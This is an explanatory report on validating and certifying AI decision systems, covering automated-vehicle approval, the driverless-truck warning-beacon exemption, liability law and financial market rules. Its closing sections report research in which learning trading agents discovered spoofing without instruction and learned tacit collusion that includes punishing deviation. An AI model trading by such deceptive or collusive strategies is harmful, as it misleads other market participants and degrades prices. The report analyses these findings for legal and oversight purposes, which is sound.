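# Validating and certifying AI decisions in automated transport and financial transactions

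## What validation and certification mean on the road and in finance

Through validation and certification, people establish that a machine is fit for use and formally vouch for that judgement. Engineers have long applied both to brakes, aircraft engines and accounting software. This report concerns their newer use on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions people used to make, such as when to brake, whether to buy a share, and whether to grant a loan or let a payment through. In transport, the main case is the self-driving road vehicle. In finance, the cases are trading algorithms, lending models, fraud checks and AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal a person has set, for example by placing an order or making a payment.

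Lawmakers wrote much of the law in both fields before these systems existed, and assumed that a human would make the decisions. Road law is the clearest example. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) describes two separate regimes, one that checks the vehicle and another that licenses the driver. A learner shows physical fitness, passes a test of the rules and then drives for an examiner. Society accepts such a small sample of driving because the driver is responsible for what happens afterwards. In an automated car, the driving system is part of the product, so whoever approves the car also has to judge how it drives.

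### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the system is fit for its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. Certification is a formal statement, by an authorised body or, where the law allows, by the maker, that a system meets set requirements. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses "software validation" more broadly, for all the work of making sure that software works as intended, including verification.

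Automated valet parking shows how verification differs from validation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars using it to 30 km/h and requires them to stop for the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. In verification, testers place such an object in the car's path, in spots such as behind a curve, near the top of a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and check whether the car stops. They then remove the object and check whether the car continues.

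But the manufacturer specifies the size of the smallest relevant object. If it chose the height of a six-year-old, the car could pass in every position and still run over a toddler, and no test against that specification would reveal the fault. Someone validating the system would have to catch it by finding out who walks in car parks. The approval authority has some chance to do so, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. Certification comes at the end, when the authority issues its certificate.

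A bank might use a program to buy a large block of shares while keeping the cost down. The program chooses when to trade, how to split the order and which trading venues to use. To verify it, a tester confirms that it never sends an order above its size limit and that it finishes in the time allowed. To validate it, the tester has to find out whether it keeps costs down in a live market, including on a day when prices jump and other firms' programs react to its orders. Usually no public body will certify it.

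Mistakes at the simpler stage can be ruinous. Bakkar and colleagues recount that in August 2012, new code at a market-making firm sent a mass of erroneous orders to exchanges, and the firm lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes. The cause was a software defect, which verification is meant to find.

### What an automated driving system is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving while it is active. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's technical rules for approving such systems, the task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination.

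Driver assistance does some of the same things, but it belongs in a different category. Most people in the field use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) sets out with examples:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
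| 1 | Helps continuously with steering or with speed | Drives |
| 2 | Helps with both at once | Drives, and supervises throughout |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system reaches its limits |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | Need not drive at all within those limits |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Need not drive (no such vehicle is on sale) |

An ADS is a system at Level 3 or above. For anyone who has to approve a vehicle, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most, because it determines whether the person or the system is driving. A Level 2 car may keep its lane and distance for hours on a motorway, but the person in the seat remains responsible for everything it does. The United Nations rules on "driver control assistance systems" class them as Level 2 because they perform only part of the control of the vehicle. An approver can therefore assume that an attentive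 person will catch the system's mistakes, although people may not stay attentive. At Level 4 the approver cannot assume this, because there may be nobody in the vehicle.

Every ADS in service also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A domain might exclude snow, motorways or darkness. Evidence of safety applies only within that domain. A good record on wide, dry streets is weak evidence that the same car is safe in fog, and two companies' crash rates are not comparable if they come from different domains. The system also needs to respond safely when conditions change. The EU rules provide for a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop.

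Limited domains can still carry a lot of traffic. By September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state utilities regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

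### Two ways onto the road

Before a new vehicle design goes on sale in Europe or Japan, a public authority examines and certifies it, a process called type approval. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets the standards and the regulator checks afterwards.

For an ADS in the EU, the manufacturer files a document describing the system, its operational design domain, its safety concept and the manufacturer's own verification and validation. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the system against the EU's specifications, and the system receives a certificate if it passes. Member states can still regulate where and how approved vehicles operate. Since 2022 fully automated vehicles have entered the market through a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across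 the Union. In March 2026 the European Commission took the first step towards lifting this cap, for valet parking only. A 1958 treaty commits its members to recognise one another's type approvals under UN regulations, and a United Nations (2026) draft, Regulation No. 185, would bring automated driving systems under the treaty.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and may then sell them without type approval from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can test vehicles for compliance, investigate them and have them recalled. Its published test procedures are for its own use, and manufacturers do not have to design vehicles so that NHTSA can run those tests on them (NHTSA, 2020).

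For an automated driving system (ADS), the content of the American standards is a bigger problem than the fact that makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA wrote the standards mainly around vehicles with human drivers, and they do not yet include a required level of driving performance. A company can therefore truthfully certify a car whose driving no federal official has examined. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency has begun work on performance requirements for ADS, and the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking that would lead to objective, repeatable tests of driving competence. Meanwhile, the states have taken different approaches.

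Under type approval, an outside examiner assesses the system, but the methods for doing so are in dispute. The Congressional Research Service found that developers, universities and research institutes had not agreed on how to assess vehicles from Level 2 to Level 4, so their benchmarks and findings varied.

### In finance, the licence belongs to the firm

Banks need authorisation for the services they provide, but usually not for their software. Bakkar and colleagues, three of whom worked at the Bank of England, write that financial regulators are generally neutral about the technology a firm uses and do not prescribe how the firm tests it. Supervisors expect the firm to manage software failure as one of its operational risks, and can fine it when things go wrong. The firm tests its own trading algorithm and decides when to switch it on. Public certificates for trading algorithms or lending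 models are rare.

This resembles self-certification by car makers in the United States, except that car makers have a published technical standard to certify against, and financial firms often have nothing comparable. For example, a firm might require a learned model to identify a minimum share of the bad borrowers in a benchmark set of past loans before approving it. Bakkar and colleagues report that this minimum often differs from firm to firm. Regulators have issued guidelines on estimating credit risk, but very few on similar uses such as pricing.

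Supervisors go further in some areas. They require banks to validate certain models, chiefly those that measure risk. In algorithmic trading, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published a statement in 2018 that covers both validating algorithms and testing their deployment. The EU's AI legislation, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, came closer to the way Europe regulates cars by classing creditworthiness checks as high-risk and setting requirements for data, transparency, safety and control.

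Licensing the firm lets it revise its code often without waiting for a regulator each time. It also puts scrutiny on the firm's controls, which heavily affect how much damage an algorithm can do. The drawback is that outsiders see little of the evidence. A customer refused a loan has no certificate to consult, and a supervisor comparing two firms may find that they approved their models against different standards.

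Financial firms relied on machine learning well before the current wave of AI. In a 2019 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two-thirds of the UK firms that responded already used it in some form, most commonly for fraud detection and customer service. The median firm had live applications in two areas of its business and expected that number to more than double within three years. These figures are seven years old, so they give only a minimum for current use.

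### Why a learned model is harder to check

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the difficulty in the rest of this subject comes from that difference.

Bakkar and colleagues give the example of software that scores loan applicants. An engineer starts with a general requirement, to determine whether a customer is creditworthy, and breaks it into precise steps. The software must collect the applicant's identity, income and credit record, calculate a probability of default by a set method, and convert the result into a score. Because the engineer has written down the method, a tester can work out the correct answer and compare it with the software's. If a trained model replaces the set method, the developer chooses a goal and supplies the data, and training produces the rules, perhaps as hundreds of decision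 trees whose results the software averages. The tester can still measure how well the model would have done on past borrowers and check that an applicant with terrible finances gets a high probability of default, but there is no longer a line-by-line specification of what the model should do with a particular applicant.

The problem grows as a single model does more of the work. Many driving systems have separate components for perceiving the scene, planning a path and controlling the car, and engineers can write requirements for each. In an end-to-end system, one learned model turns sensor input into driving decisions, with no boundary between components where engineers could run checks. The same design exists in trading, where a model can learn a strategy by trial and error in a simulated market. Bakkar and colleagues write that such a model often has no meaningful low-level requirements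 to test. A firm can feed a trading model live prices and record the trades it would have made without placing them. This is useful, but it cannot show how other traders would have responded, because unplaced trades do not move the market.

No one can list all the inputs either. A black-and-white image of just 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, a number more than 3,000 digits long, and a car's cameras produce far richer images many times a second. Programmed software also has too many inputs to list, but a programmer's rule covers a whole class of them at once. If the code blocks every order above a limit, a tester can read the rule and reason about orders that nobody has tried. A learned model has no such rule to read, and it may treat two inputs that look alike to a person quite differently.

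Testers therefore rely on samples, which often closely resemble the training data, so a rare case missing from the training data is likely to be missing from the test too. Bakkar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision system mistaking an obstacle for a road marking. The International Transport Forum warns that even billions of kilometres of driving would not guarantee that nearly all safety-relevant events had occurred.

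A model can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. If every cat in a set of training photographs is on or near a couch, the model may have learned to recognise couches, and a test set drawn from the same photographs will not reveal the mistake. Engineers can usually find and change the faulty component in programmed software, but retraining on new data may be the only way to fix a learned model. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour in cases unrelated to the fault, so the old test results no longer apply. Change is risky even in ordinary software, and was the largest source of IT incidents at UK financial firms in the Financial Conduct Authority's 2018 figures.

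The International Transport Forum warns that AI code in a vehicle may rewrite itself after certification, so that the certificate was issued for a different system from the one now in use. This applies to systems that keep learning in use. A maker can avoid the problem by freezing the model and releasing updates as numbered versions, and the EU rules provide for an identification number for the software that matters to the approval. Even then, somebody has to decide with each release how much of the old evidence still applies. NHTSA faced this problem when manufacturers applied for exemptions from its standards. It found that a single set of terms for a vehicle's whole life was often impractical, because the system's abilities and its operational design domain kept changing. Since June 2025 its approach has been to pair an exemption with operating permissions that it can revise as the system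 develops.

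## Traffic and vehicle rules that assume a human driver

Anyone who wants approval for a driverless vehicle starts by reading rules that assume a human driver. Traffic codes govern what the driver does, equipment standards list what a manufacturer must provide for the driver, and licensing law determines who may drive. Most of these rules cause no trouble for a driverless vehicle, but the rest fail in different ways that need different fixes.

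### Sorting the rules

The first question about each rule is whether a vehicle can comply with no human aboard. In the United States, a truck driver whose vehicle breaks down must get out and set warning triangles on the road. A driverless truck cannot do that, so this rule belongs with those that require a human.

Even when a vehicle can comply with a rule, complying may no longer protect anyone. US law requires a display of the gear positions in the driver's view. A manufacturer could meet this standard by fitting the display in a car with no steering wheel or pedals, but nobody aboard would have any use for it.

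Other rules depend on a driver's state of mind or licence. California defines reckless driving as driving in "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. Software can swerve across three lanes as dangerously as any person, but it has no state of mind for a court to assess. Licences raise a similar problem. American truck drivers need extra endorsements, most of which require a further test, to pull double trailers or tanks or to carry passengers or hazardous materials. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, avoided this problem in the terms of its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), which bar driverless trucks from any trip that would need such an endorsement "if a human driver were present".

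The remaining rules still work without a human driver. For example, a stopped truck must flash its hazard lights to warn drivers coming up behind it, and a computer can switch them on as easily as a person can.

The rules have to be sorted clause by clause, because a single regulation can contain clauses of different kinds. The hazard lights and the triangles, for example, come from the same section of the trucking rules. The answer also depends on the vehicle, since rules made for a human driver still serve a purpose if a person might drive it. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, holds that any vehicle with manually operated driving controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if it also has an ADS. By such controls it means steering, accelerator and brake controls placed where an occupant could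 use them, whether or not anyone is doing so.

It also helps to record the purpose of each rule. A regulator can delete a rule whose purpose no longer applies. If the purpose still applies, someone has to show that another method serves it equally well, which can take years.

### Warning triangles for a truck with nobody in it

Section 392.22 of the federal trucking rules applies when a truck stops on the road or shoulder for any reason other than traffic. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, put out three warning devices. On a divided highway, the devices go roughly 10, 100 and 200 feet (3, 30 and 60 metres) behind the truck. If a bend or the crest of a hill within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver moves a device towards the obstruction so that approaching traffic reaches the warning first.

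The obvious substitute is flashing lights on the truck itself, but two more rules conflict with this. One permits only reflective triangles or burning flares, and the other requires exterior lamps to burn steadily, with a few exceptions. A driverless truck that relies on flashing beacons therefore needs relief from three rules.

Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, applied for that exemption on behalf of themselves and "similarly situated companies". They proposed amber beacons mounted high on the cab. FMCSA can grant an exemption only if it would likely achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the level without it. The agency requested comments in March 2023 and received 51 responses, of which 25 were broadly in favour and 25 raised concerns. Supporters pointed out that setting out triangles is dangerous because someone has to walk along a live highway, sometimes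 at night or in a storm.

FMCSA refused in December 2024. Most of the reasons it gives in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) concern two studies that the companies had submitted. In one, sponsored by Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive around a closed track and encounter a stopped truck in three places. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted.

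Much of the dispute was about whether a driver approaching from behind can see the beacons in time. Triangles are placed behind the truck, but the beacons are at the front, ahead of the trailer, so a driver may well see the back of the trailer before seeing any light. The companies maintained that the beacons were visible from behind, but FMCSA found the evidence inconclusive. Neither study had photographs or video showing when the beacon, the triangle or the truck came into view. The studies also did not test a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether drivers were reacting to the beacons or to a large truck on the shoulder.

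A beacon on the cab is also farther from approaching traffic than warning triangles placed behind the trailer. If the farthest triangle is 200 feet behind the trailer and the cab is some 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, the beacon is about 260 feet farther down the road than that triangle, a distance a car covers in nearly three seconds at 65 miles an hour. To give drivers the same notice, the beacon has to be visible from that much farther away, and on a bend it may not be.

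The track study's one result on this point came from the location just after a curve, in daylight, where 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons and 12 of 12 detected it with triangles. FMCSA called the beacons' performance significantly worse. That is too strong statistically, because if three misses fell at random among 24 runs, all three would be with beacons about one time in nine. But the companies had to show equivalence, and so few runs cannot show that either.

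Aurora's roadside study covered many vehicles but few conditions. It tested each device for eight minutes on each of four road shapes, by day and by night, so the beacons ran for about 64 minutes in total. Overall, slightly more motorists responded to beacons than to triangles, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road and light. FMCSA also objected that people had apparently stopped the trucks and switched on the lights in both studies, so neither showed that an automated system would do so promptly. The application covered unnamed carriers and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", so the agency was unsure what it would be approving and invited a narrower request.

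Aurora sued over the refusal. In October 2025 FMCSA granted a waiver, and Aurora planned to drop the case, according to TruckDriversUS, a trade news site. The waiver ran for three months at a time and was much more specific than the 2023 proposal. It set the colour, brightness and height of the beacons and required a backup power source. It kept trucks mainly to Interstate highways and required carriers to report any crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been. Other carriers could use it after certifying in writing that they met the terms. The final renewal, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), covered 10 July to 9 October.

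Meanwhile, Aurora had asked for a five-year exemption, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) put the request out for comment in April. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks, expected to have more than 200 automated ones by the end of the year, and thought thousands might operate under the exemption within five years. It resubmitted the two 2022 studies and added its record from the first waiver period, when 34 trucks covered over 500,000 miles with no beacon faults that Aurora knew of and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on.

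The beacons matter only when a truck has stopped, so the relevant exposure is the nearly ten hours they were on, not the high mileage. With zero collisions in ten hours, the 95% upper confidence limit is about three collisions per ten hours, though nobody thinks the true rate is close to that high. The record shows that the beacons switched on and stayed on, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they warn people as well as triangles do.

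Drivers objected to the same gap. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that the evidence did not reflect the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks encounter. Others worried about bends, hills and trailers stopped at an angle that blocks the lights. In a comment that CDLLife published, the owner of a three-truck fleet pointed out that triangles need no power, so they stay visible after a total electrical failure. The owner also wanted independent testing so that the public would not have to take a technology company's word.

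FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, as *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported on 8 October. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) sets out the terms. The exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and covers Aurora and any other carrier with equivalent trucks that notifies the agency and shows that it meets the conditions. The beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time the waiver allowed, and carriers must file annual reports. The trucks still may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.

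The new terms answer several of the objections from 2024. FMCSA now knows what the device is, who is using it and how often it comes on. The evidence on visibility seems to have changed much less. According to Cruz, the agency relied on Aurora's earlier studies and test data, together with the new controls, to conclude that the device is at least as safe as triangles. It also gave weight to sparing drivers the walk into traffic, a benefit it had set aside in 2024 because the trucks in question would have no drivers except during tests. Aurora's second application did cover automated trucks with a person aboard, which made this benefit somewhat more relevant, though it still does not apply to trucks with no one in the cab.

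### American standards for cars without controls

Unlike trucking rules, which govern how companies operate, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards govern how manufacturers build vehicles. NHTSA is rewriting these standards one at a time for vehicles that have an automated driving system and no manual controls.

| Standard | What it requires | What that was for | Does the purpose survive? | Proposed change |
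|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear display in the driver's view | Preventing gear-shifting errors | No | Drop the display |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wipers | A clear view for the person driving | Only for the vehicle's sensors | Make both optional |
| 110 | Tyre placard on the "driver's side" | Correct tyres, pressure and load | Yes | Move it to the left side |
| 135 | Foot pedal for the brakes, hand or foot control for the parking brake | Letting the driver stop and hold the car | Yes, but without the pedal | Drop the pedal and keep the stopping distances |

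The gear display is the easy case. A driver who mistakes reverse for drive can back into someone, but in a car without driver controls, the ADS selects the gear and already has that information. NHTSA also considered whether the display might help people in or around the car, and concluded that it would not, since they cannot tell from the current gear what the vehicle will do next.

The requirements for wipers and defrosters are less simple. NHTSA reasons that this equipment provides visibility for a human driver and does not meet the same safety need when nobody can drive the vehicle. That is true of the windscreen, but an ADS relies on cameras and other sensors that also collect rain, ice and dirt. Removing the old standard loses little, because it would not have protected a camera on the roof. However, removing it does not create an equivalent rule for an ADS, which would require the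 sensors to stay clear.

Only the wording of the placard rule is out of date. Whoever inflates the tyres or loads the boot still needs the information, but a car without controls has no driver's side. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would let manufacturers put the placard on the left side in certain positions, or submit another location to NHTSA for approval.

The brake standard's requirements for driver controls have to be separated from its limits on stopping distance. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, calls the requirement for foot and hand controls an "unworkable regulatory barrier" for cars built without them. NHTSA would drop the pedal requirement but keep the strict limits on stopping distance, which matter just as much to pedestrians when no human is driving. Testing remains difficult because a brake test traditionally begins with a person pressing a pedal, and without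 one the tester needs another way to command a hard stop. NHTSA has been consulting since 2019 on how to test vehicles without these controls.

As of early December 2026, all these changes still appear to be proposals. Comments on the gear display, wipers and defrosters closed in April. NHTSA published the brake proposal on 26 June and later extended the comment period by 30 days. The proposal on lamps, Standard 108, is further behind, and its comment period ran until 25 November. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reports that it would also allow special lights to identify vehicles that are driving themselves.

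In March 2022 NHTSA issued a final rule amending its occupant protection standards, which had located seats and crash-test dummies by reference to the driver. The contents list reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, includes a change from "steering wheel" to "steering control" and new treatment of terms such as "driver's side". The rule also excluded vehicles designed never to carry people from some occupant protection requirements. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that many barriers will remain even if NHTSA adopts the newer proposals, because other important standards also require manual controls.

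### Who answers for the driving

Rewriting equipment rules does not settle the harder question of who is responsible when an automated car runs a red light. Traffic law has always held the driver responsible.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 allowed driver assistance systems if they met UN technical rules or the driver could override them or switch them off, but it still assumed a human driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with the technical rules and with the domestic law on its operation.

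The article creates a legal fiction with narrow effects. It applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, so a car that may lawfully drive itself in one member state does not gain the right to do so in another. It also does not assign the driver's duties to anyone else, so each country must do that itself. The United States is not a party to the convention.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among three parties. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, applies for the vehicle's authorisation and is responsible for how it drives, judged against a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The user-in-charge is a person aboard who could take over. If a journey has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee it.

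The user-in-charge has an immunity while the automated feature is on. They commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, so they get no points on their licence if it speeds. They remain responsible for things like insurance and the vehicle's condition, and they must be fit to drive because the system may ask them to take over. Once the time allowed for that handover has passed, the immunity ends and they are the driver again, even if they are not yet paying attention. The immunity protects people from blame for software they cannot control, but it depends heavily on the handover being long enough and hard to miss.

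For the company, the Act mostly replaces driving offences with regulation. The authorities can fine an authorised entity, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Criminal law applies if a company withholds safety information or gives false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This addresses the rules that depend on a state of mind, because a court can examine what people in the company disclosed instead of asking what the car intended. Victims can be compensated without waiting for these proceedings, since under an Act of 2018 the insurer pays them first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

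Some American states have taken simpler approaches. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law and treated the system itself as licensed. Since July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of non-compliance to its manufacturer. Both approaches identify a company, which is enough for an offence such as an illegal turn but less helpful for one that requires wilful disregard.

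### Choosing a repair

An exemption makes sense when a rule's purpose still applies but there is little evidence yet for a substitute. The regulator can attach conditions, collect data and withdraw permission if things go badly. The National Fraternal Order of Police supported the first beacon application partly because the data could inform a wider revision of the rule. However, an exemption can become normal practice before anyone has tested the substitute properly. Using beacons on thousands of trucks for five years is a large experiment, but reports on their use will not show how a warning triangle would have performed at the same spot. Legal limits can also make exemptions impractical for large numbers of vehicles. US law has long capped many exemptions from vehicle standards at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

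Amendment works best when a rule no longer serves a purpose, as with the gear display, or when only a word in it no longer fits, as with the placard. It treats every company alike, and none has to apply for an exemption. NHTSA expects that without the change to Standard 102, manufacturers would seek exemptions rather than install a useless screen. But deleting a rule is permanent in practice and comes with no reporting requirements. A regulator should therefore be confident that nobody still depends on the rule, which is least clear for the wiper proposal.

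A functional equivalent keeps a rule's purpose but changes the method it requires. For stopped trucks, the rule might require that approaching drivers receive a recognisable warning at a stated distance, on bends as well as straights, by whatever device the carrier chooses. Critics of the beacon application wanted something similar. One transport union called for larger studies of warning devices so that the standard itself could be updated, and a union federation thought the companies should have petitioned for a new rule. This seems the best of the available repairs for the triangle requirement, and it would also serve trucks with human drivers. It takes longer because someone first has to measure how well triangles work, and neither 2022 study compared them with a truck that had no warning device. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the US Department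 of Transportation now plans regulations for driverless trucks. These could eventually replace the exemption.

Only a statute can settle who is responsible. A safety agency can excuse a truck from carrying warning triangles, but it cannot grant a passenger immunity from prosecution or make a software company responsible for a car's driving. Legislation can also deal with many rules at once. The British Act, for example, lets ministers amend older traffic law to clarify how it applies to a user-in-charge. But legislation is slow. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government aimed to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

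## Market and payment rules that assume a human decision maker

Only a few road offences, such as reckless driving, depend on the driver's state of mind, but in financial markets state of mind often separates a crime from ordinary business. On an American futures exchange, a trader who places a large order and cancels it a second later has committed a crime if they meant to cancel all along, but has done nothing wrong if they changed their mind. Payment law similarly depends on whether a person approved the payment. When software trades or pays on its own, there may be no human intent or approval to establish.

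### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel. It works because other traders treat the list of waiting orders as a sign of supply and demand. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader offers large quantities for sale at $3.04, then $3.03, and so on. Other traders think there is a glut, and the price falls. The trader then buys a small amount at $3.00 and cancels the large orders within milliseconds.

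Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010 and defined it as placing an order to buy or sell with "the intent to cancel" it before it trades. Prosecutors have to prove that the trader had this intent when placing the order, but not that the price moved.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the Union, defines manipulation first by its effect. An order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly mentions algorithmic strategies and covers cancellations as well as orders. Purpose still matters somewhat, because a trader can argue that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. It matters more in criminal law, where an EU directive requires member states to punish serious manipulation committed intentionally.

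Michael Coscia's case shows how a court establishes intent when a computer places the orders. In August 2011 Coscia, a futures trader, began using two programs he had commissioned. In one copper trade he offered five contracts slightly above the market price, while the software placed large buy orders at rising prices until someone bought the five. The software then placed sell orders for 184 contracts, and Coscia bought five contracts back one price step lower. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks he repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

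The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park's program cancelled the large orders if a set time had passed (usually some milliseconds), the small order had filled completely, or a large order had begun to fill. The last condition is the most damaging, because a trader who wants a trade does not withdraw the order when it starts to fill.

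Coscia's trading record was also evidence of his intent. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway, so nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. The court answered that legitimate traders cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. It upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

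### When the model finds the tactic itself

A firm could produce much the same trading record without anyone asking for a decoy. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, all of them programs. Ten of these imitated high-frequency traders that predict prices from the balance of waiting orders, which makes them easy to fool. Byrd first checked that a hand-written spoofing program could make money in this market, then replaced it with a learning agent. The agent could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or wait. Its only reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. Without any instruction to deceive, it found that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

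The kind of evidence that convicted Coscia would not prove intent here. The programmer would truthfully testify that the instruction was to make money, and nobody wrote the conditions for cancelling orders because the system learned them in training. Statistics on filled and cancelled orders would still show the pattern, but at Coscia's trial they mattered as evidence of his intent, and here there may be no person whose intent they show. Byrd quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, that reckless trading does not constitute spoofing, so proving carelessness would not be enough either. A charge of fraud also requires intent. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, which had heard Coscia's appeal, ruled against three former JPMorgan traders on that charge, but they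 too had meant to cancel their orders.

The gap probably narrows once somebody notices the pattern in the order logs. A manager who sees it and leaves the model running is in nearly the same position as Coscia, so firms have an awkward incentive not to check the logs.

Byrd's experiment shows that a learning agent can discover spoofing, but not how often agents in real markets do. The agent chose from a short list of actions that included all those needed for spoofing, and its market included traders who were misled by it.

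### Trading agents that learn to hold back

Competition law has a similar difficulty with collusion, because it depends on finding an agreement between competitors. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading agents could earn the profits of a cartel without such an agreement. The agents act as speculators and are given an asset's true value. When they buy, the price rises towards that value and their profit on each unit shrinks, so they would earn more in total if they all bought less than they would when competing.

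A simplified version of the model shows the temptation. Two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by $1.

| | Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 and $15 |

Each earns more if both limit their buying, but either can gain in the short run by buying more. Human cartels usually deal with this by talking and threatening retaliation. The agents in the experiment could not communicate and did not know whom they were trading against.

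The simulated market also had "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker set the price, weighing accuracy against the cost of holding stock. Each agent used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. It kept a table with an estimated long-run payoff for every order size in every situation, where a situation consisted of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each trade, the agent updated one entry:

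new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, set at 0.01, controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The agents mostly tried orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended a run only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

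The agents earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of conditions. With two agents and little noise, their profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10% higher than under competition. On the table's scale, each would earn $17.50. The market became less liquid, and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

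In markets with little noise and many investors who ignored news, the agents learned something like a threat. They traded cautiously as long as the last price suggested that the others had too. Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the price with an unexpected order from the noise trader. A very small disturbance changed nothing. After a larger one, all the agents traded aggressively for about two periods, which cost them money, and then became cautious again. When the agents could no longer observe the last price, their extra profit fell to zero. This is strong evidence that they were using the price to monitor one another.

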